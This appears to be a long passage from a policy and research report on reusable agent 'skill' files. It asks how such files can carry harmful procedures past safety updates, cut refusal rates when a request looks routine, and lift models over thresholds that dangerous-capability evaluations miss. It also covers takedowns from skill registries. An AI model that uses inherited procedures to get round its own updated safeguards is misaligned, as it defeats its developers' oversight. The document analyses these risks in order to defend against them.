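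*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that accumulating records of completed harmful tasks made agents steadily less safe, while records of refusals made them safer but less useful. This suggests that a skill library could preserve an older model's caution as well as its willingness to carry out harmful tasks, depending on which runs the agent saved.

A factorial experiment could separate these possibilities. It tests every combination of several factors, so researchers can see whether the effect of one depends on another. A basic version would need four:

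| Factor | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Author of the skill | A model from the executing model's provider; another company's model; a person |
| Date of writing | Before the safeguard update; after it |
| Safeguards on the executing model | Old; new |
| User's request | States the harmful aim; only asks the agent to use the skill |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. To test 100 procedures in each combination, the researchers would need 2,400 sandboxed runs, plus control runs with no skill and with neutral text of the same length. They would record both refusals and unsafe actions, since an agent may agree to a task and then fail at it.

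The main question is whether an old skill reduces the benefit of an update. Let U_old(k) and U_new(k) be the unsafe action rates under the old and new safeguards with skill k, and let ∅ mean no skill. For explicit requests, the lost benefit is

L = [U_old(∅) − U_new(∅)] − [U_old(k) − U_new(k)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the update lowers the unsafe action rate from 60% to 10% when the agent has no skill, but only from 80% to 50% when it has one written before the update. The rate falls by 50 points without the skill and 30 points with it, so L is 20 points. If L were the same for skills written after the update, the date would not matter and researchers could concentrate on what the skills contain. Real rates close to 0% or 100% would need more careful statistics.

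Which model wrote a skill could affect whether another model carries it out, because the text of the skill may differ. A model with stricter safeguards might include a step to check whether the people on the list have consented, and that step could prompt the executing model to stop. An older model might leave it out. To test this, the researchers would have to remove any label showing who wrote each skill and keep the tools and agent program the same.

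The effect of the date of writing is harder to isolate because, after the update, the author model may refuse to write many of the procedures, and those it still agrees to write are likely to be milder. Comparing all the old skills with all the new ones would then make the old ones look more dangerous just because they cover more harmful subjects. The researchers could compare only the procedures that both versions of the model were willing to write, and report separately how many the updated version refused.

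Researchers would also need two executing models that differ only in their safeguards. A new commercial release usually changes the model's abilities as well, which would make it unclear whether the safeguards caused any difference in behavior. Outside researchers could avoid this problem by adding safeguards to an open-weight model themselves. For a hosted model, only the provider can make such a pair, and once it retires the old version, nobody outside the company can test it.

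## Is an exported skill anything more than an ordinary written information hazard?

An exported skill is somewhat more than an ordinary written information hazard when the task is done on a computer. The agent supplies much of the competence that a person would need to follow written instructions, so the skill works more like a program than a manual. For laboratory and workshop tasks, a skill is still close to a manual. In both cases, the harm it adds depends on what its user could have done without it.

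### Bostrom's information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, create a *data hazard*. A general idea, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission, can create an *idea hazard* even without the details. Information that is already public can still create an *attention hazard*, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to search through, and pointing to an effective one shortens the search.

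The script in `profile-contacts` is a data hazard. Copying contact details off the web is too familiar to be an idea hazard, but a registry listing could be an attention hazard, since it shows a working method to people looking for sales leads.

Once someone has installed the skill in an agent, it better fits another of Bostrom's categories, the *information infrastructure misuse hazard*, in which an information system works as designed but serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a government database that a less trustworthy government later inherits, much as the marketing firm's new colleague inherits a working scraper.

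Part of what a skill does falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. In a footnote, Bostrom excludes the harm that commands do, such as a dictator's order to invade. Most sentences in a SKILL.md file are instructions. An agent that loads them may simply start work, whereas a person who reads them learns how to do something and then decides whether to do it.

### The case that a skill is only text

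The argument against treating exported skills as a special hazard is that safety updates do not reach any other saved text either. If the employee had copied model A's answer into a notebook in February, the June safeguards would not have changed the notebook. Manuals and exploit code (code that takes advantage of security flaws in software) have circulated for decades, and nobody expects a publisher to recall every copy. People also shared scraping scripts long before language models existed. On this view, the skill format adds little more than a name and a description.

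Deleting a saved skill also barely hinders its user, because a capable model that is willing to help can write a new `profile-contacts` in minutes. On this view, developers should concentrate on what models will do rather than on saved files. Trying to suppress the files could backfire. Bostrom notes that censored books often gain readers, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

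The argument is right about persistence. If skills differ from other text, the difference has to appear when somebody uses one.

### Why written instructions often fail people

A manual is useful only to a reader who can follow it, and many can't. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this among physicists building the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The Canadians had published papers and received visitors from around the world. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. Those who did build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one.

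One problem, Collins later told Physics Today, was that anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Written information could also make a job look harder than it was. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that they required great precision, and could not make them. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked.

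These readers lacked *tacit knowledge*. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines this as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, diagrams or formulas. In the paper's example, a Moscow group had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals lose their vibrations exceptionally slowly. Nobody in the West could match the measurement until 1999, when a member of the group worked alongside physicists in Glasgow. The Glasgow team's leader said they mainly learned patience from their visitor, who would keep making tiny changes for days before accepting a result.

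Similar problems have slowed weapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) describes how Soviet scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the protocol to the site then took three more years of experiments. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concludes from studies of past programmes that success depended on how they organised and managed the work as well as on expertise, and that secrecy made sharing knowledge harder.

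### How far an agent removes the barrier

The colleague at the marketing firm can use `profile-contacts` without knowing how a web page is built. The agent reads the instructions, runs the script and returns a spreadsheet. The user still needs a working agent and a rough idea of what to ask for, but no longer has to be able to follow the procedure.

Computer tasks also leave better records than laboratory work. An agent's log can include every command and reply, so a skill based on that log may preserve steps that a human author would forget to mention. The table applies Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge to such a skill.

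| Kind of knowledge | Why a human reader misses it | What a skill for a computer task can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps back tricks of the trade or has no space for them | Include them, since a log records them and a file has plenty of room |
| Mismatched salience | The author does not realise that the reader needs to know something | Include steps that nobody thought to mention, but not software settings that were already in place |
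| Ostensive | The author can show it but cannot describe it | Usually avoid the problem, because the agent works through commands, text and screens |
| Unrecognised | The author does something important without knowing that it matters | Keep the command, unless whoever writes the summary leaves it out |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Nothing, so the executing model must already have the ability |

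How much of this survives depends on how the skill is made. The extraction method in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* discards failed operations, so its skills don't record what went wrong. A record of the Glasgow experiments made this way would lose most of the evidence for their main lesson, which was to keep repeating the measurement with small changes. A skill that a model writes after troubleshooting with a user can keep both the failures and the fixes, as a good manual does.

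Scripts go further than either. Collins observed that difficult experiments can become routine when someone packages them in a "turnkey" form that removes the need for tacit knowledge. A tested script does this for a computer task, but only while the software it depends on stays the same.

Models face a version of the same barrier, since an agent can fill in the steps a skill leaves unstated only if it is competent enough, and weaker models often miss them. But an agent can often try a step, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas the Glasgow physicists might spend more than an hour pumping the air out of the chamber before a single measurement.

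For physical tasks, most of the barrier remains. An agent can explain a laboratory protocol and suggest why it failed, but someone still has to handle the materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI-generated steps are just more written information, that they can contain critical errors, and that a novice cannot tell which advice is wrong. A correct protocol can fail in a new place because of differences in equipment, chemicals or the acidity of the water.

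Other analysts disagree and think that AI tools can overcome much of the barrier by giving instructions and helping users troubleshoot. The Soviet history cannot settle this dispute, because the workers at Stepnogorsk had paper protocols and no assistant to question at each step. It does show that detailed instructions were not enough even for a state factory with trained staff. A skill for a physical task would become more like a program if a robot could carry it out, but the robot experiments described earlier involved handling tasks much simpler than laboratory work.

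### Automatic loading and cheap repetition

A person has to decide to open a manual before it has any effect, but an agent can load a skill that its user has forgotten or never knew about. The text also has to match the task to have much effect, as the comparison of matched skills with unrelated text showed.

An exported skill also makes repetition easy. Copying details from 10,000 profiles by hand would take a person weeks, and the boredom might put them off. An agent with `profile-contacts` can work through the list overnight and do it again the next month. Ordinary software has long been able to do this, so the script is not new in this respect, but now anyone who can type a request can run a page of plain English in much the same way.

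Some security researchers already treat a skill's text as something to scan before use, which would be an unusual precaution for a printed manual. The detector in *SkillScreen* (2026) scores a skill's Markdown text for signs of an attack and sends high scores to a human reviewer. It does not analyse behaviour found only in the accompanying code.

### What courts have said about text that works

US courts have dealt with functional text since the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, in source code and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and required a licence to export any of the three, though it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

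In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before publication. The government had argued that source code differs from recipes and how-to manuals because it can operate a computer directly. The majority replied that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that a little "direct functionality" does not remove its protection as speech. They added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to censor speech. They considered the English instructions even closer than the code to the core of First Amendment protection.

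A SKILL.md file comes close to the judges' example, since it contains ordinary English that a computer system follows. But their opinion did not become binding law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. A district judge ended the lawsuit in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

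The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) was less favourable to publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. For other code, judges must look at how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what it communicates. The court drew a comparison with earlier cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

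The judges upheld the dismissal of the case because the company had not explained what its gun files did or what ideas they expressed. They did not decide whether the files are speech. The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

The Third Circuit's approach would make it important how a skill is used, though neither case concerned agent skills. A security teacher who publishes a SKILL.md file for students to discuss is communicating with people, while someone who supplies the same file only for agents to run has a weaker claim to be expressing anything. A registry listing may serve both uses, and readers can't tell from the text alone which one its author intended.

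### Whether the gun files stayed available

TechRadar's *3D gun blueprints downloaded 100,000 times, US gov orders take down* reported that people downloaded the first gun design 100,000 times in two days in 2013, before the State Department ordered its removal. The company took it down, but other internet users already had copies.

In July 2018 the State Department settled with the company and dropped its objections to publication. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement within days and extended the block in August. According to ABA Journal's *Judge extends online ban on 3D gun blueprints*, the company then began selling the files on flash drives. The Register (2018) reported that the designs were already on mirror sites and many had been available for years. The company put its files back on its own website in 2020. It now screens visitors and excludes people outside the United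 States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

The deflationary argument predicts this outcome, but the outcome does not show that restrictions are pointless. Fortune (2018) argued that governments rightly ban some digital material, such as images of child sexual abuse, even though they cannot eliminate it. Restrictions can still make a file harder to find or riskier to share. The number of remaining copies is also a poor measure of the harm they make possible, which depends on what people could do without them.

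### The marginal-risk test

The *marginal risk* of a skill is the harm a user does with it minus the harm the same user would do with the best alternative they already have:

ΔH = H(skill) − H(best alternative)

The alternative might be asking the model from scratch, searching the web, hiring a programmer or using a different model. A rough way to estimate H is

H = n × (1 − r) × c × d

Here n is the number of attempts, r is the chance that the model refuses, c is the chance that it succeeds if it does not refuse, and d is the harm from each success. A skill can raise n because it takes little effort to run, lower r because it makes the task look routine, or raise c because it contains a working method.

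The table uses invented numbers and assumes that n and d stay the same. Each user can use only the model in that row.

| Executing model | Refusal: without skill → with skill | Success if not refused: without → with | Harmful tasks completed: without → with | Added by the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model that never refuses | 0% → 0% | 10% → 50% | 10% → 50% | 40 points |
| Strong open-weight model that never refuses | 0% → 0% | 90% → 95% | 90% → 95% | 5 points |
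| Strong guarded model, user states the harmful aim | 99% → 99% | 90% → 95% | 1% → 1% | About 0 |
| Strong guarded model, request looks routine | 80% → 50% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 48% | 30 points |

A weak model gains most from a skill, because it wouldn't refuse the task but doesn't know how to do it. This fits the large gains that some small models made with borrowed libraries of precise functions. A loosely written skill could instead make a weak model worse at the task, and the skill's marginal risk would then be negative.

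The deflationary argument works best for the strong open-weight model. Some of these models rarely refuse harmful requests. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents on harmful web tasks, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct requests while the open-weight Qwen-2-VL-72B hardly ever refused. Users can also remove refusals from open-weight models, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) lists such a version of Qwen3.5 among its references. Someone with such a model could have it write a new scraper, so `profile-contacts` would save them only a little time.

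For guarded models, the wording of the request matters most, as it did for GPT-5.4-Mini. Refusals drop when a user has the skill and leaves the aim unstated, but the skill may not account for the whole drop. A user without the skill could also hide the aim by describing the same steps in innocent terms. The marginal-risk test requires that comparison, which Jiang and colleagues did not run, so the 80% in the table is a guess and the true gain from the skill could be much smaller.

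The marginal risk also depends on whether users can switch models. Anyone able to run the strong open-weight model already has a 90% success rate and would do worse by loading the skill into the weak or guarded model. The added risk therefore comes mostly from people who lack the hardware, knowledge or motivation to switch, including many office workers, who use whatever agent their employer provides.

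Some people who use an exported skill have no harmful aim. The new colleague at the marketing firm may ask for a list of potential customers without ever thinking of scraping profiles. Without `profile-contacts`, model B might have asked where the contacts should come from, or searched a directory of businesses that publish their details. The work would then have been harmless, so the skill adds nearly all the harm, even though any programmer could have written it. Bostrom describes a similar hazard in a badly designed email program that makes it too easy to send a private reply to everyone in the address book.

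## Do dangerous-capability evaluations count the skills a model can inherit?

Dangerous-capability evaluations can count inherited skills, because testers decide which files a model may load, but it is less clear whether they do. OpenAI's published account of its tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentions neither skill libraries nor memory from earlier work. Good skills have raised scores on benign tasks by 16.6 points on average, and a similar gain on dangerous ones could lift a model over a threshold that it missed without them.

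A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a developer had tested the weak model from the marginal-risk example with an empty skill library, it would have completed 10% of harmful tasks, not 50%.

### How an evaluation runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a process in which the developer first defines a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human intervention.

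Testers then need tasks that stand in for the real danger. For one biology test, scientists added realistic mistakes to laboratory protocols they had used and wrote 156 questions about what had gone wrong. The threshold was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with PhDs. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI considers several results together before it assigns a level.

A model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculates scores that count refusals as successes and, for the most sensitive biology tests, reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as failures and 90.0% when they counted as successes. Only the second score exceeded the 80% threshold.

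### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. Testers improve the prompts, allow more time for reasoning, give the model several attempts, add tools, and build or choose *scaffolding*, the agent software around the model. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look safe. For the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort but ran its everyday safety tests at the lowest settings, because most people use the model that way.

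Eliciting a model's capabilities can take many tools and a lot of time, as the expert-led cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra show. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access, debuggers, the target's source code and up to 64 helper agents. A test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure, because Astra needed 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser build. That build turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

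The score therefore belongs to a whole set-up, which can be written as

E(θ, h, t, b, k)

where θ is again the model's weights and k its skill library, h is the agent software, t the tools, and b the budget of time and attempts. Each part can change the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same tasks and skills in two agent programs, and it completed 61.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

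A tester who leaves the skill library empty is still choosing a value of k. The tester measures E(θ, h, t, b, ∅), but after release people may run the same weights with hundreds of installed skills, some of them written by discontinued models.

### What the current documents cover

OpenAI names prompting and scaffolding among its elicitation methods, and calls its results a lower bound because longer runs, fine-tuning or different scaffolding might bring out more capability. Its account of the capability tests does not mention skill libraries or memory, but Astra may still have had them. Codex can load skills, some agent programs come with skills built in, and Astra had web access in the expert-led tests, so it might have found public skills there.

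In the expert-led tests, the experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not offer it knowledge or ideas or steer its research, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the model could do on its own. A skill file could supply much of what this rule excluded, such as which parts of a browser are worth examining and which approaches waste days. An agent that loaded the file would still be working without human intervention, even though an expert had done some of the thinking months before.

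The European Union's rules are broader. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concerns only the few companies that provide what the Commission calls "the most advanced models". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the chapter as requiring signatories' elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. It lists as examples test-time compute (how much the model may compute while answering), rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

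Skills and memory are not on that list, but the general requirement arguably covers them. A company that sells its model inside an agent with a skill registry expects customers to install skills, so a test with an empty library does not match the expected use. It also does not match the abilities of a misuser who can install a public skill with one command. A company could answer that "scaffolding" and "tools" already include whatever its testers thought relevant.

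The institute also compared eight developers' 2025 practices with the Code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons-related tests, scoring that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. These measures give a model more chances to use what it already knows, so they are a poor substitute for a skill, which can add something the model does not know.

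OpenAI's account does not show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind counts inherited skills in its evaluations, and outside tests can show this only if the testers describe their set-up. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with its own conclusion about how well Claude Mythos 5 could do AI research. If both had tested the model with an empty skill library, their agreement would show little about what it could do with inherited skills.

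### How much curated skills add

*SkillsBench* is the most complete measurement of the performance gap between a model alone and a model with good skills. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and software engineering. Each task comes with skills that people chose for it and an automatic check of the result. The skills are allowed to explain how to solve a class of problems but not to contain the answer to the task. Li and colleagues ran every task three times without skills and three times with them, with each of 18 combinations of model and agent program, for a total of 9,396 runs.

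| Agent program and model | No skills | Curated skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 |

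*The first two columns of figures are percentages of tasks completed.*

The 16.2-point gain cited in the *SoK* survey came from an earlier version, with 86 tasks, seven combinations and 7,308 runs. The two averages are close but not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current task set with an earlier 86-task snapshot and found only 79 tasks in both, some of which had changed.

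The gains from skills vary too much for a developer to test a model without them and add a fixed allowance. An allowance equal to the average gain would have been too small for 11 of the 18 combinations. A model's score without skills doesn't predict its gain either. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored well above GLM 5.1 without skills but ten points below it with them.

The seven cybersecurity tasks are the closest to what dangerous-capability tests measure. Skills raised the average success rate on them from 29.5% to 48.4%. The rate rose from zero to 81.5% on a task about detecting intruders in a network, but fell by 7.4 points on one based on Suricata, a network-monitoring tool. Both tasks are defensive, and seven tasks are too few to show what skills would do for an attacker.

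### Skills that the models wrote themselves

Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting each task. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Sometimes the model never opened the skill it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated with confidence.

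Skills inherited from another model may still be harmful. The models in that test wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas Huang and colleagues tested skills written from recorded runs and found that most of them helped. GPT-5.4 completed 37.2% of the spreadsheet tasks without a skill and between 41.5% and 51.8% with one, depending on which of five models had written the skill from GPT-5.4's own runs.

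A skill library built up over months of use resembles the second experiment more than the first. An old library might therefore help a new model even if testers see no benefit when they ask the model to write itself a skill on the day of the test.

### A model that crosses the threshold with a library

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 55% on a test of cyberattack skills, and a new model scores 45%. The developer concludes that the model does not need the strictest safeguards. A skill library that added 10 points would reverse that conclusion, and 15 of the 18 combinations in *SkillsBench* gained at least that much. The average gain would raise the new model's score to 61.6%, while the smallest would raise it to 49.1%, still below the threshold.

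The developer should also give the library to an older model that is already on the market. Otherwise a high score might only show that the library contains most of the attack. The figures below are invented.

| | No library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, already public | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 45% | 62% |

Here only the new model passes 55%, and only with the library, so releasing it would make a new level of harm possible. If the older model had scored 60% with the library, people could already cause that harm, and withholding the new model would prevent less of it. A full estimate of marginal risk would also count a user's other options.

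Real decisions are sometimes close to the threshold. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 level, which concerns help with creating novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting how well altered viral shells assemble, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600 for Critical ability. By contrast, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, so no skill could have raised its score.

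None of this shows that a library would add 10 or 17 points on a dangerous task. *SkillsBench* probably overstates the usual benefit even for benign work, because its organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. People had also matched the skills to the tasks, yet performance still fell on 13 of the 87. The knowledge needed for a serious attack may be secret or unwritten, and many steps towards a biological weapon take place in a laboratory.

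The benign results could also understate how much skills help with dangerous tasks. Li and colleagues found the largest gains in fields that need specialised procedures seldom found in training data. A developer who removes hazardous material from the training data creates the same kind of gap, and a skill could fill it. The benign results justify running the test on dangerous tasks, but they are not enough to predict the outcome.

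### Whether good elicitation already covers skills

Testers can put a skill's text in the prompt and add its scripts to the model's tools. Specialists who spend weeks improving the prompts for one test are in effect writing a skill for it, which may be better than any in a public registry. *SkillsBench* found a 16.6-point gain from skills, but its runs without skills used only the task's instructions, so an expert elicitation team might have achieved part of that gain without any skill.

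This argument is convincing when the testers know the subject well and may use their knowledge. OpenAI's expert-led tests deliberately prevented the experts from using theirs. Testers who rely on the model to write its own guidance face the problem seen with the self-written skills. Testers also have a few weeks before a release, while other people keep improving skills for as long as anyone uses the model.

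Testers could settle the disagreement directly by taking the best set-up they can devise and adding a library of skills written by people outside the team. If the score hardly moves, their elicitation was good enough. If it jumps, they missed something, and they can read the agent's log to see which skill made the difference.

### Why nobody can test every library

Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills in a collection made around the end of April 2026, including some duplicates between sources. Developers added 33,692 on the busiest day. Running each skill once on a single task would take about two million runs, and there are roughly two trillion possible pairs of skills. Private libraries would add more skills that outside testers cannot see.

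Testers are already short of time. SecureBio got access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute did not finish its agent-based tests of how well monitors can oversee GPT-6 Astra, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

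Testers cannot try every skill, but they can still run a useful test, just as they learn a lot from a few good prompts without trying every one. A small library may improve a model's performance more than a large one. In *SkillsBench*, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained about 10. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause, but the result gives no reason to think that testers must load a whole registry to find a model's best performance.

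### A standard library

The simplest design is a fixed set of skills that testers use for every model. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, propose a way to measure its effect. An agent attempts each task with no skill, with a skill that a person has picked for it, and with a whole library installed from which it must choose for itself. If the three average scores are P₀, P_S and P_A, then

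gain from the right skill = P_S − P₀

loss from having to find it = P_S − P_A

The score with a hand-picked skill approximates what a capable attacker could do, since they would pick the right file. The score with the whole library is closer to what happens when an ordinary user types a request and the agent selects the skill. Dong and colleagues call the hand-picked condition an upper bound, but that holds only for the skills they tested, since someone could write a better skill later.

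They also run every condition with memory off and on. With memory off, each run starts in a new folder with no notes or history, so repeated runs are independent and easy to compare, but the agent loses anything it might have learned from months of work. A dangerous-capability test needs both versions because an agent's notes from earlier successes can serve the same purpose as a skill.

The number of runs grows quickly as models and agent programs are added. Dong and colleagues plan to test 11 models in four agent programs under six conditions, with three runs per condition, so their four research tasks alone will require 3,168 runs. They published the design in November 2026, while the runs were still in progress. A developer testing one new model in one agent program under the same conditions would need only 18 runs per task.

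A library on a dangerous subject would itself be hazardous, so testers would have to restrict access to it. They could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so that outside reviewers with access could later confirm which version a test had used. Companies could also share a library for tests they have in common. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

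Testers would need to decide how much the skills may reveal. A skill containing a complete attack would let almost any model pass, and the score would reflect the file more than the model. Limiting the library to general methods, as both benchmarks do, avoids this problem but understates what a real attacker with a complete recipe could do. Running separate tests with each kind of skill would show how much the model contributes in each case.

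Safeguard tests should also include the skill library. A capability test tries to remove the effect of refusals, while a safeguard test measures whether the released version refuses. SecureBio tested the same GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint, a saved set of weights, with different safeguards switched on. An early variant without the external filters rarely refused requests about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Adding a skill library to such a test would show whether the model still refuses when the request comes with a ready-made procedure.

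### The developer's own library

A company's staff may use its agents for months before a release, and the skills those agents accumulate could suit the company's work better than any public skills. This matters most for tests of AI self-improvement, which measure how much a model could speed up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of them, which was below the threshold for "High" ability. A library of OpenAI's own debugging procedures might have raised that figure. The testers would first have to remove any skill written while fixing those bugs, or Astra could look up the answers.

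GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for self-improvement, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer whose model falls just short of such a level has good reason to test it with the skills its own researchers use every day. The developer could also test it with skill libraries built by earlier models, since these often help.

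### Retesting when public skills improve

The best skills available to a model can improve after release while its weights stay the same, so an evaluation from September may be out of date by March. The developer could retest at fixed intervals, and sooner if a new public skill greatly raises the model's score on a harmless companion test. For cyberattacks, the companion test could ask the model to find flaws in software built for training. This test would be cheap enough to run often, and the developer would repeat the dangerous test early only when the companion score moved by an agreed amount.

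The companion test could miss an important change, because gains on one kind of task may not appear on another. It would work best if it closely resembled the dangerous-capability test and the developer had already checked that scores on the two tended to rise together. The developer would also need to keep the original checkpoint, agent software and library, so it could run the old and new skills side by side and attribute any difference to the skills.

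If a released model then crosses a threshold, its provider can strengthen the safeguards on the hosted version. The skill that raised the model's score may also work in other companies' models, so those companies would need to hear about it privately before anyone described it in public.

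## How far does taking a skill down from a marketplace go?

A takedown makes a skill harder to find and usually stops new installations from that marketplace, but it does not remove copies that people already have. Of the four copies of `profile-contacts`, the public registry could delete only its own. The mirror site's operator would have to delete another. No registry controls the other two, which are on the employee's laptop and in the marketing firm's shared repository.

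### Registries that host files and registries that link to them

Some registries store skills on their own servers. ClawHub mostly works this way, although some of its listings point to files on GitHub. Other registries only index files that authors keep elsewhere. Vercel, the cloud company that runs skills.sh, explains in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* that anyone can publish a skill in their own GitHub repository, and the site lists it once people install it. The simplest registries are hand-picked lists. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), a "curated marketplace" is often just a file that names other repositories.

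The operator of a hosting registry can delete the file, but the operator of an index can remove only the link, and anyone who knows the repository's address can still install the skill. Most agent programs accept such addresses directly. *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw's guide to its command-line installer, covers installing skills from ClawHub, a skills.sh listing, any Git repository or a local folder. If ClawHub removed `profile-contacts`, the new colleague could still install it from the laptop copy with one command.

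| | ClawHub | skills.sh | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the files are | Mostly on ClawHub's servers | In the author's own repository | In repositories that GitHub hosts |
| How to report a skill | A button on the skill's page | Vercel's security disclosure process | GitHub's abuse reports |
| What the operator can do | Hide or delete a version or a whole skill; ban the author | Hide the skill from search and rankings, or drop the listing | Disable or delete the repository or account |
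| Copies already installed | Stay until the user removes them | Stay until the user removes them | Stay until the user removes them |

### From report to removal

Suppose the public registry in the example is ClawHub, and someone whose details the skill collected wants the skill removed. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, any signed-in user can report a skill that is malicious, misleading or against the site's rules. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits scraping contacts for spam and "lead extraction paired with unsolicited outreach". That could well cover `profile-contacts`, but its instructions only cover filling a spreadsheet, not what the user will send to the people on it. The person would also need to know that the skill exists, and someone who receives an unwanted sales email can't tell which skill file produced the address.

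ClawHub can also find problems itself through automated checks. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, these mainly test whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents match what a user would expect. `profile-contacts` does exactly what its description promises, so it could pass. A staff member would then have to decide whether its purpose breaks the rules.

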